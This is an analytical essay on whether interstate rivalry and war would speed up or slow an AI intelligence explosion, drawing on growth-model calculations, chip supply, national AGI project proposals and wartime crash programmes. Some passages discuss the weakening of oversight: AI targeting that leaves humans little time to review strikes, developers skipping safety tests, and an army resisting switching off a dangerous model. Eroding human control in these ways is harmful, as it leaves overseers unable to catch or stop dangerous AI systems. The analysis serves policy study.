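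A state that copies a rival's software raises its own A in a single step. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that America's lead in algorithms might within a few years be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and that China could erase that lead by stealing the algorithms. China could also steal a finished AI system that does research and use it to start its own intelligence explosion. If a rival had fully automated research and as many chips as the leader, but software only a tenth as good, a theft that closed the gap would save it about 28 months, using the values in Chan and colleagues' example. The leader would gain nothing, so theft brings the second takeoff closer to the first. It would speed up the first only if the leader responded by dropping its own precautions.

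Some evidence points to copying on a large scale. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that some witnesses at a June hearing said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. But extraction is less useful to a racing state than stealing methods, because training on another model's answers transfers some of what that model can do but reveals little about how to build its successor.

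Rivalry can also lead to more sharing. The committee described China's release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on those models. Open releases raise A for every developer whose own software is worse.

### Why a race cannot create an explosion by itself

These measures need not change r, the returns to research effort. Tripling C multiplies the growth rate by the same factor at every level of software quality. Each doubling of A therefore still takes less time than the last if r is above 1, by the same proportion as before, and more time if r is below 1.

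Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, which makes r about 0.83, and software would normally take 4.5 months to double the first time. Tripling C makes progress 73% faster at once. But ideas keep getting harder to find, and by the time software is 243 times better, progress has slowed to its original pace. Reaching that point takes about 26 months with the extra chips and 46 without them. Saving 20 months could matter a great deal to the states involved, but it isn't an explosion. A state that kept adding chips at a steady rate could hold progress at a steady exponential pace, but progress would slow again when the supply of new chips stopped growing.

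A race can make an intelligence explosion start earlier and run faster, but only if r is above 1, so that the technology permits an explosion. The explosion can start earlier because competing states fund the larger training runs that make AI good enough to take over the research.

Hardware is a partial exception. The relevant estimates of r hold the number of chips roughly constant, and Chan and colleagues note that r would be higher if compute and data grew along with labour. A state that used AI to design chips and to build and run factories would add a second feedback loop, and progress might then accelerate even if it would not with software alone. But each cycle of the hardware loop takes years, so it is unlikely to produce a takeoff lasting months.

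### What tripling the compute would do

The following new calculation uses Ord's expression for AI labour in Chan and colleagues' example, in which progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. If a state triples C on the day AI takes over all the research, progress becomes 3^λ times faster at every level of software, and every duration shrinks by the same factor. The table keeps r at 1.39 and assumes the first doubling would take 4.5 months without the increase.

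| λ | Time until progress is ten times faster | Speed-up from tripling C | Time to reach the same software with triple the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 17 months | 4.7 times | 3.7 months |
| 1.00 | 23 months | 3.0 times | 7.7 months |
| 0.70 | 32 months | 2.2 times | 15 months |
| 0.50 | 44 months | 1.7 times | 25 months |

In the first row, which uses the λ of 1.40 that Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic, the extra chips turn a transition of nearly a year and a half into a hard takeoff. In the last row, the takeoff is gradual with or without the extra chips. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, in which case tripling the compute could make research at most three times faster. That would still be a large effect, cutting 23 months to just under 8.

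The calculation ignores several things:

- It assumes that all the extra chips go to research immediately and that no essential work is left to people.
- It treats chips only as a way to run more AI researchers. They would also run more experiments, so the calculation could understate the gain if experiments are the main bottleneck.
- It ignores the generation time. If improvements took effect only once every three months, tripling C in the first row would cut the time from 27 months to 12, rather than from 17 to 3.7.
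- It leaves out anything a rival might do in response, including sabotage.

Generation time makes the largest difference. With continuous improvement, the takeoff in the first row takes only a little longer than one large training run. A state with plenty of chips would then gain more from shortening training runs and tests than from adding chips.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang (the compute overhang that OpenAI worried about in 2023) could let a project triple its compute overnight, which would be impossible if the chips had to be manufactured first. The chips would already exist and would only need a new use. Chips that answer customers' questions run copies of a model. An automated researcher would also be a copy of a model, so the same chips could run it as soon as the operator loaded the software.

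Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers assumes that OpenAI switches all of its chips to running them, which would leave none for customers. A company would hesitate to go that far, because customers help pay for the chips. A government could cover the lost revenue or order the company to make the switch. States in a race might therefore use more of the overhang than the market would.

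Suppose a company uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research. Using all of them for research would double C, which would make progress 1.4 times faster if λ is 0.5 and twice as fast if λ is 1. If the government also merged four such companies that had learned nothing from each other, C would be eight times what each had before, and progress would be between 2.8 and 8 times faster. After that, the state would have no more chips to reassign, and C would grow only as fast as factories delivered new ones.

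Running many copies of an AI researcher is easier than training one huge model on the same chips. A training run needs the chips to exchange data constantly, which favours putting them in one place with enough power to run them all. Separate copies of a model can work in different data centres. A sudden merger would therefore expand the AI workforce sooner than it would produce a larger model.

### Proposals for a national project

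Aschenbrenner described a government-led crash programme in *IV. The Project*, another chapter of his 2024 series. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might keep their private owners and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He wanted the project to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI).

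He expected the government to do little until late and then act very quickly. He based this on March 2020, when the American government went within weeks from playing down Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP on the response. Such a surge would be more likely to shorten the takeoff than a programme that grew steadily over a decade, because much of the new compute would arrive after AI had begun to do the research.

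*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about investment, AGI and military competition but rejects his conclusion that the state will take over AGI development. Governments that consider a technology vital can still buy it from private companies. In late 2026 the leading American AI companies were still separate, though Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028.

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Specifically, the report proposed that Congress let the government sign large multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defence give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system. All 12 members of the commission, which advises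 Congress, approved the report.

The contracts would raise C gradually, as companies built new data centres. A DX rating moves a buyer to the front of the queue, so AI projects would get chips and power equipment ahead of other buyers. Neither step would pool the companies' existing chips or take any away from their customers. The commission's plan would therefore do more to bring the takeoff forward than to make it faster, at least until the new data centres opened.

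### How large a national training run could be

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how much compute an American project could gather. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's chips, and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Those peaks were 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy.

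They concluded that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and about two years ahead of the trend. They estimated the size of the run in two ways. They first calculated that three years of spending at Apollo's share of GDP would buy enough compute for 1.2 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. They then projected Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave about 3 × 10^29.

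The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho did not expect this demand to stop the project, because power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, much of it for data centres.

The projection from Nvidia's sales counts chips that companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that even without faster construction, pooling them would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, or about a year of normal growth. An older study, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, assumed that one company could obtain 10% to 40% of the available chips. On that assumption, a project with all of them would have 2.5 to 10 times as many as a single company.

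A state that pools compute to start the takeoff early gets less of a speedup during the takeoff. Suppose that pooling multiplies compute by 4.5 and brings full automation forward by a year. Because capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, the project would start with only about 1.4 times the compute that the largest company would have had a year later. If λ is 0.5, research would be about 17% faster. If the government instead waited to pool compute until AI could already do the research, the full factor of 4.5 would make research about 2.1 times faster.

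Berg and Ho also give reasons why their estimate could be too high. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and the project's own demand could push up prices. Developers scale up through a series of test runs, which take time however much money is available. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, took longer to train and needed much more human effort than expected.

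### The Defense Production Act

The American government already has some of the powers that a crash programme would need. The Defense Production Act, a law from the early Cold War, lets the president put national defence orders ahead of others. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilisation into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Donald Trump used the act to get companies to make ventilators during the Covid pandemic, and Joe Biden used it to increase the supply of baby formula.

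Berg and Ho think a national AI project could use the Defense Production Act to get power equipment first and requisition electricity from plants near its data centres. They point out that the government invoked the Act more than a hundred times during the pandemic. They also note that by mid-2025 the Department of Energy had repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project and indicated that it would use its powers to help.

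Presidents can also use the Defense Production Act to slow AI companies down. In January 2024, the Biden administration used it to make developers report safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In February 2026, the Pentagon put pressure in the other direction by giving Anthropic an ultimatum (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

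The next major use of the Act was to replace munitions, not to support AI. The war with Iran had used up American munitions, including critical interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In a memorandum of 11 June 2026, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, Trump found a possible "direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". A government at war may put other urgent needs ahead of AI research.

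In November, the Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relayed a *Washington Post* report that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The law doesn't let a president choose who runs a company, but an administration official told the *Washington Post* that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the discussions had taken place.

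The government did not pool rival AI companies' computers or take chips away from their customers in any of these cases, and those are the two measures that would raise C fastest. Presidents have used the Act readily and for many purposes, but this is weak evidence that they could use it to merge the AI industry within days.

### How a race could slow research down

A national project would also add less money than the comparison with the 1940s suggests. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are already investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Berg and Ho's assumption about spending therefore no longer distinguishes a crash programme from ordinary commercial investment. The state could still spend more, but much of the computing power it could add quickly would come from pooling chips that companies already own.

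Secrecy could cancel part of that gain. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. To prevent such spying, Aschenbrenner proposes measures including strict vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave. His core team would have a few hundred researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues think AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. A project meant to win the race could therefore delay takeoff by excluding most of them.

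Secrecy would slow research less after full automation, when copies of an AI do the work and need no security clearance. It is therefore more likely to postpone a takeoff than to slow one that has already begun.

Compartments could slow the AI researchers too. Security rules often let each team see only its own part of the work, so teams repeat each other's experiments and miss useful results. If this makes every researcher less productive by the same proportion, δ falls and progress slows, but r stays the same. If duplication gets worse as the workforce grows, λ falls, and so does r. For example, if λ drops from 0.5 to 0.35 while β stays at 0.36, r drops from 1.39 to 0.97, just below the level at which progress accelerates. In that case, a secretive race would prevent an explosion that open research would have allowed.

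Official procedures also take time. Aschenbrenner himself expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and recalls that more than two years passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 and a full-scale effort to build the atomic bomb. If giving the staff security clearances and moving them to a secure site took six months, that would be longer than the fastest takeoff in the table (3.7 months). To speed up such a fast takeoff, a government would have to merge the companies before the takeoff began, or take control only of the chips and leave the researchers where they were.

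## How earlier wars changed the speed of technology

Historians and economists have measured what some government crash programmes achieved in earlier wars. Most of the evidence comes from the Second World War, when the United States built the first atomic bombs, mass-produced penicillin and made far more aircraft than leading economists had thought possible.

### From fission to the first atomic bomb

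The discovery that made the atomic bomb possible came nine months before the Second World War began. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then calculated that this process, called fission, releases an enormous amount of energy.

The American government reacted slowly. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official Department of Energy history, records a first payment of $6,000 in February 1940. Through most of 1940, universities did the research, mainly with money from private foundations. Most of the dates below come from Atomic Archive's chronology, also titled *The Manhattan Project*.

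| Date | Months since the discovery | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | 0 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission |
| October 1939 | 10 | President Roosevelt sets up a committee on uranium |
| February 1940 | 14 | The government makes its first payment |
| July 1941 | 31 | A British committee, codenamed MAUD, concludes that a bomb is feasible |
| January 1942 | 37 | Roosevelt approves work on a bomb, six weeks after Pearl Harbor |
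| December 1942 | 48 | Fermi's reactor runs in Chicago, and Roosevelt approves the production plants |
| June 1944 | 66 | The workforce peaks at 125,310 |
| September 1944 | 69 | The first large plutonium reactor starts up |
| July 1945 | 79 | The first bomb test takes place in New Mexico |

Nearly half the time had passed before Roosevelt gave his approval. The crash programme then took three and a half years, longer than its supporters had hoped. In 1941 the MAUD committee thought a bomb could be ready in about two years, and in March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, told Roosevelt that 1944 was possible. An American review in May 1941 had ruled out a bomb before 1945.

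### What the money bought

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), the Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate. The report puts spending in the project's peak year at 0.4% of GDP, as Berg and Ho did. It also puts Apollo's peak at 0.4%, which is half of Berg and Ho's figure.

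In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) estimated from a once-secret personnel report that about half a million people, or roughly one American in 250, worked on the bomb during the war. Many left quickly. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, a fifth of the construction workers quit or lost their jobs each month.

Monthly spending on the Army's Manhattan Project rose from under $1 million in December 1942 to $111 million in August 1944, according to accounts reproduced in a reader's comment on Wellerstein's article. By the end of 1942, when Fermi's reactor had shown that a chain reaction worked, the project had spent less than 1% of its eventual total, so nearly all the spending came after the basic science.

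Most of the Manhattan Project's spending went on factories. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, accounted for 63% of the spending up to the end of 1945. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, and its related sites had a couple of thousand employees at most.

The Manhattan Project's leaders saved time by funding several methods at once, because they did not know which would work. In November 1942 they decided to skip pilot plants for the main production methods and go straight from laboratory research to full-scale factories. This is the closest historical parallel to an AI developer dropping a round of tests to develop each generation faster. Skipping the pilot plants saved time but caused trouble. The first large electromagnetic unit at Oak Ridge shut down for maintenance in December 1943, and the second had similar problems a month later.

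The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge, which had received much of the early money for separating uranium, because the engineering looked too hard to finish in time. The centrifuge later became the standard way to enrich uranium. A crash programme favours the method that will work soonest, which may not be the one that would advance the technology furthest.

The scientists at Los Alamos did make one major invention under pressure. In July 1944 they gave up on a gun-type plutonium bomb, because it would have gone off too early, and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. They tested an implosion bomb almost exactly a year later. But they had already been working on implosion and knew precisely what problem they had to solve.

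### How much sooner the bomb came

Nobody knows when a country at peace would have built the first atomic bomb. Other countries' first tests, listed in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, give a rough comparison. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and Britain seven years after, but both already knew that a bomb was possible and had learned from the American project. Their first devices were plutonium implosion bombs, the type the Americans had tested in 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum.

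The followers took four and seven years even with this help, which suggests that the American project was fast. But both were recovering from a ruinous war, and the dates of their tests do not show when they began a full-scale effort. The dates of the later tests, from France's in 1960 to Pakistan's in 1998, depended largely on when each government wanted a bomb and could afford one, so they are weak evidence of how long the work had to take.

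World War II probably affected the Manhattan Project most by getting it started. Few governments at peace would have spent $2 billion on factories for a weapon that might not work. This is evidence that rivalry can make an AI transition begin earlier, but weaker evidence that it can make one faster.

### Wartime research contracts

The bomb was only one of the government's research programmes. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that Bush headed. Between 1940 and 1945, the OSRD signed 2,254 contracts with 461 firms and universities, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

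Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. They measured what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 came from OSRD research, then compared clusters with high and low shares. The two groups followed the same trend until 1940, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the wartime contracts.

Clusters with twice the OSRD share produced 20% more patents a year by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. The clusters with the most OSRD research produced 40% to 50% more patents a year by 1970 than clusters with none. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back to their prewar level. By 1965 they had risen to more than ten times that level.

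This is good evidence that wartime research can change for decades where people invent and in which fields. But the surge faded when the war ended, and the lasting gains took 15 to 25 years to build up, far too slowly to resemble a hard takeoff. Those gains appeared only in the 5% of counties that were most inventive in the 1930s. The contracts strengthened centres of research that were already strong, and heavy government spending on the leading AI companies might do the same.

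Because the study compares places, it cannot show how much faster American technology advanced as a whole. Some clusters may have gained inventors that others lost, and patenting did fall after the war in clusters with little OSRD research. The movement of inventors within the country probably does not explain all of the difference, because American patenting in the fields the OSRD had funded also pulled ahead of foreign patenting.

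The boldest estimate of wartime speed comes from MIT, which wrote in 1946 that five years of radar work had "advanced knowledge in its field by 25 years". If so, research had gone five times faster than normal. But MIT was describing its own achievement and couldn't measure how far radar would have advanced in peacetime. Researchers had also known about microwave radar before the war but had stopped making progress on it.

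### Penicillin

The OSRD tried both to produce more penicillin by known means and to find a new way of making it. Alexander Fleming had discovered the drug in 1928, and by 1941 a team at Oxford had shown that it worked in patients. The remaining problem, which the wartime programme solved, was to grow enough of the mould that produces it. Gross and Sampat rank mass-produced penicillin with radar and the atomic bomb as the OSRD's best-known successes.

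The OSRD also hoped to make penicillin from simpler chemicals, without the mould. This project failed, and chemists did not work out a reliable synthesis until 1957. It had the same funder and the same urgency as the effort to produce penicillin from mould, but it depended on chemistry nobody yet understood, while the mould effort scaled up a process that already worked. The contrast fits what happened with the bomb, though a single pair of projects cannot prove a rule.

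### Aircraft and ships

In May 1940 Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States lacked the capacity to build that many, but in 1944 alone its factories built about twice as many. Ilzetzki used monthly records from 61 plants in *Learning by Necessity* (2023) to test whether the demand itself had made them more productive.

Ilzetzki found that each 1% rise in demand raised an aircraft plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. In the year after a rise in demand, productivity grew 60% to 100% more in plants already working near full capacity than in plants with room to spare. The government gave more orders to plants it expected to do well, so he estimated the effect using the number of aircraft of the same broad type, such as bombers or fighters, that all the other plants were building. That number depended mainly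 on military strategy and little on any one plant's efficiency.

The busiest aircraft plants had the most to gain from new methods. They were more likely to switch from building planes almost by hand to using assembly lines, sent more work to subcontractors, and did more to stop workers from staying away or quitting. Chip factories in an AI race would also be working near capacity. But the aircraft industry was young and had easy improvements left, whereas chipmaking is already among the most refined kinds of manufacturing. If the relationship that Ilzetzki found held for very large changes, ten times the demand would roughly double productivity, and the industry would still need nearly five times the labour and equipment to meet that demand.

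Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied more than 500 military products, from ships to ground vehicles. Costs usually fall as production grows, but in peacetime experience builds up steadily over time, so it is hard to tell whether experience or time is responsible. Wartime orders rose steeply and then fell, which let the economists separate the two. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience in making the product and half to a trend over time that did not depend on it. That trend might not have been the same in peacetime, because the war also affected industries as a whole.

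The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in great numbers, used to be a textbook case of workers getting faster with practice. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, the economist Peter Thompson (2001) reexamined the case using archival data on investment and ship quality. The estimates of learning changed markedly once he accounted for the new equipment the yards had installed. He also found that the yards had achieved some of the productivity gain by building worse ships.

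In a 1997 draft, Thompson attributed virtually all the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to extra equipment, lower quality, new production methods and fuller use of the yard. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the crew. The published paper makes a weaker claim, so the share due to learning remains uncertain. In either case, measuring an AI race by output alone could be misleading, because a developer can also release more systems by accepting more dangerous faults.

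### Where war slowed research

The war hindered fission research in most of the countries that pursued it. According to Gosling, important French research stopped when Germany occupied France in June 1940. Britain made much of the early theoretical progress but lacked the resources for a full bomb programme while it was fighting for survival. Japan built several cyclotrons, machines for nuclear research, but could not keep the bomb a priority as supplies ran short. The United States, by contrast, had oceans on both sides and entered the war late.

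Germany had discovered fission and, by the spring of 1940, had set aside much of a leading Berlin institute for uranium research. Yet it was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start. German scientists kept working on fission, but the government never formed a coherent strategy. So a state can have a scientific head start, a war to win and a dangerous rival, and still not mount an effective crash programme.

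Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939 warned that Germany was supporting uranium research, and the Allies feared a German bomb until an intelligence mission in 1944 found how little progress the Germans had made. By then the United States had been racing to build a bomb for two years. It did not stop after this discovery, or when Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. By that point the government had built the factories and was still at war with Japan. For AI, this may be the most worrying part of the history, because a crash programme that starts from a mistaken belief about a rival can continue after the mistake is discovered.

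War can disrupt research even in countries that are not under attack. Gross and Sampat note that in the First World War, armies drew scientists out of university and company laboratories. The OSRD avoided this by paying researchers to work where they already were, or in new laboratories at universities. It also chose projects mainly for their immediate use, putting the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it regarded rockets as weapons for a later war.

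### The crash programmes people forget

People who want a crash programme usually cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Few people cite the failures, so these examples are weak evidence of how often such programmes succeed. After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States spent heavily on new energy technology, and President Jimmy Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war". The Congressional Research Service calculates that the government spent about $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980, in 2008 dollars, which equals Apollo's average and is well above the Manhattan Project's $4 billion.

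The energy programmes nevertheless have a reputation for achieving less. One of the best-known, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell. The Congressional Research Service points out that the bomb and Moon projects each had one clear goal and one customer, the government. Energy research had to produce technology that was clean, reduced dependence on any one source and could compete in the market.

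An AI crash programme would have some features of each. The government could be the main customer for a military system, which would make the programme more like the bomb. But "superintelligence" is a much vaguer goal than an explosion or a Moon landing, and officials might disagree about whether they had reached it. Nobody has a complete list of past crash programmes, including failures, so nobody can say what the odds of success would be. Gross and Sampat think the OSRD still has useful lessons for crises, but they warn in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* against generalising too far from that war.

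### What carries over to AI

These cases are most informative about building more of something that already works. In AI, that means data centres, power plants, chips and larger training runs that use known methods. A government at war could probably speed these up, as Roosevelt's did with aircraft and uranium plants.

Earlier wars provide much less evidence about discovery. Fermi had split uranium in 1934, but neither he nor anyone else recognised it for four years. More money might have led someone to notice sooner, but a government could not have ordered a bomb in 1937, because nobody knew that fission existed. A crash programme could therefore do more for AI if the path from AGI to superintelligence is mostly a matter of scale and engineering, as the bomb was by late 1942, than if it still needs an insight that nobody has had.

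History is an even weaker guide to the feedback loop at the centre of an intelligence explosion. Neither radar nor penicillin could do research or make researchers more inventive, so the research workforce grew only as fast as governments and companies could recruit people. The wartime record can help estimate how much extra labour and money speed up research, which the growth model represents with λ, but it cannot show what happens once the technology itself does the research. The absence of a hard takeoff in past wars is therefore weak evidence that a future war could not cause one.

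The Manhattan Project gives some idea of how long a state needs to mobilise. It reached its peak workforce 22 months after the Army set it up. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI research is already going ten times faster after 17 months. A government that waited until AI had taken over the research, and then had to recruit and build on the scale of the 1940s, would reach full strength too late to affect most of that takeoff.

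## What a war today would speed up and what it would destroy

During the Second World War, the enemy could not reach most American factories. AI is far more exposed, because nearly all AI chips come from Taiwan, about 110 miles from mainland China. How a war would affect a takeoff therefore depends largely on where it is fought. A regional war elsewhere could leave the chip supply intact. A war over Taiwan would probably cut off most new chips, while those already in data centres kept running. A general war between nuclear powers could destroy the data centres as well.

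### The war on Iran and the chip supply

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) finds that a long closure of the strait probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing power.

The closure cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from gas. But electricity cost TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten its factories. Chipmakers also use helium to cool silicon wafers, and about a third of the world's supply comes from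 the Gulf, but they can outbid most other buyers. American data centres were largely safe from the price shock because the United States produces more gas than it uses.

Iran also struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, disrupting service, and its Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a giant data centre under construction for OpenAI. But the Gulf was never likely to host more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, and its investors supply only tens of billions of dollars a year to an industry that may soon spend more than $1 trillion.

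AI progress did not visibly slow in 2026, and METR estimates that it sped up at Anthropic. A war can evidently raise energy prices and damage data centres without much effect on AI research, as long as the chip factories keep working.

### What war adds to a race

An army at war wants systems it can use within weeks, so it favours products that already work. Its orders bring AI companies money, which can pay for research. But heavy military use could leave less computing power for that research, because a chip analysing satellite images for the army can't run an AI researcher at the same time.

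War also makes it easier for a government to suspend rules. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum in the month the war began, although the dispute had started earlier. A company finds it harder to refuse such a demand when it can be accused of putting soldiers at risk.

A fast enemy puts pressure on an army to automate its decisions. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to approve each strike, and the enemy's system can choose a target and fire in one. An army that keeps the person gives the enemy nine extra minutes to move or fire a missile launcher. Its commanders can shorten the review, let one person approve targets in batches, or remove the person. Both sides may prefer a war in which people approve every strike, but neither wants to be the only one waiting for approval.

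The war on Iran showed how fast targeting can become. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers can review targets at the same time, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one, but the pace left little time for slow checks.

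One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

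The dispute illustrates how a rule that a human must decide may be followed formally but provide little oversight if the officer has little time to question a target that software has suggested. The agreement on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November has the same weakness.

But using AI in war does not by itself improve AI. A system that finds targets faster does not write better training methods or design better chips, and an army can use it without changing any quantity in the growth model. A thousand strikes in a day are therefore not evidence of an intelligence explosion. The war matters more for whether people could stop one. An army that depended on a model would resist switching it off, even if its developer had found that it was dangerous. The developer could still pause work on the next model, though, if the government allowed it.

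### How much of the chip supply is in Taiwan

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chips range from 62% to nearly 100%, mainly because they count different chips in different years. Bloomberg Economics (2026) gives 62% for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, based on factory capacity in 2024. ITIF (2025), an American think tank, gives 92%, from a 2023 paper that put the American share in 2022 at zero. Neither figure is specific to AI chips, for which Taiwan's share is higher. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) wrote in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Taiwan produced virtually all of them.

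TSMC has since expanded in the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the company's total commitment at $265 billion, for 12 chip factories and packaging plants. Four of the factories, added to the plan in July, will make some of TSMC's most advanced chips, according to Fortune (2026). The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that the American government wants domestic factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan's economy minister doubts that American capacity will ever match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).

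After a factory makes an AI processor, another plant has to join it to its memory, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does about 90% of this work, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of weak points in the supply chain. In 2025, a factory in Arizona still had to send its chips to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it unlikely that the United States would gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

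Chip production in Taiwan could stop without a direct hit on a factory. Bloomberg Economics expects an invasion to begin with missile strikes on military sites, many of them close to economic centres, along with cyberattacks that could cut power and water to the factories. Engineers might not come to work during a siege, and a blockade would stop supplies from arriving and chips from leaving. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), so a shortage of one chemical can halt production.

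China would probably not gain a working chip industry by winning a war over Taiwan. Rob Toews, an AI investor, argues in *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI* (2023) that Taiwanese or American forces might destroy the chip factories before China could capture them, and that even undamaged factories need constant supplies and servicing from foreign companies that would refuse to help.

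Bloomberg Economics puts the cost of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output. It expects production of advanced electronics outside China to fall by 75%. American output would fall by 6.6%, and perhaps by more if the loss of Taiwan's factories caused a stock-market crash. AI companies that rely on investors' money to buy chips could then run short of money as well as hardware.

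### How long such a war would delay AI

Some argue that a war over Taiwan would delay advanced AI by years because the chip factories would take so long to replace. Toews wrote in 2023 that Samsung, the company best placed to take over, would need years to match TSMC's output of AI chips even in the best case. When Samsung began making its most advanced chips in 2022, only 10% to 20% of them worked, compared with as many as 80% at TSMC. Chip designers would also have to adapt their designs to Samsung's machines. Informal estimates range from other companies catching up with TSMC in 20 months to chip production staying severely reduced for about 15 years. They vary so widely because little is known about which engineers, machines and suppliers would survive.

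Some chipmaking capacity would remain, and AI companies could outbid most other customers for it. Samsung and Intel could switch from making phone and laptop processors to making AI chips. But the war would disrupt shipping from South Korea, where Samsung has its factories, and Intel buys some of its own chips from TSMC. The supply of new AI chips would most likely fall sharply, but not to zero.

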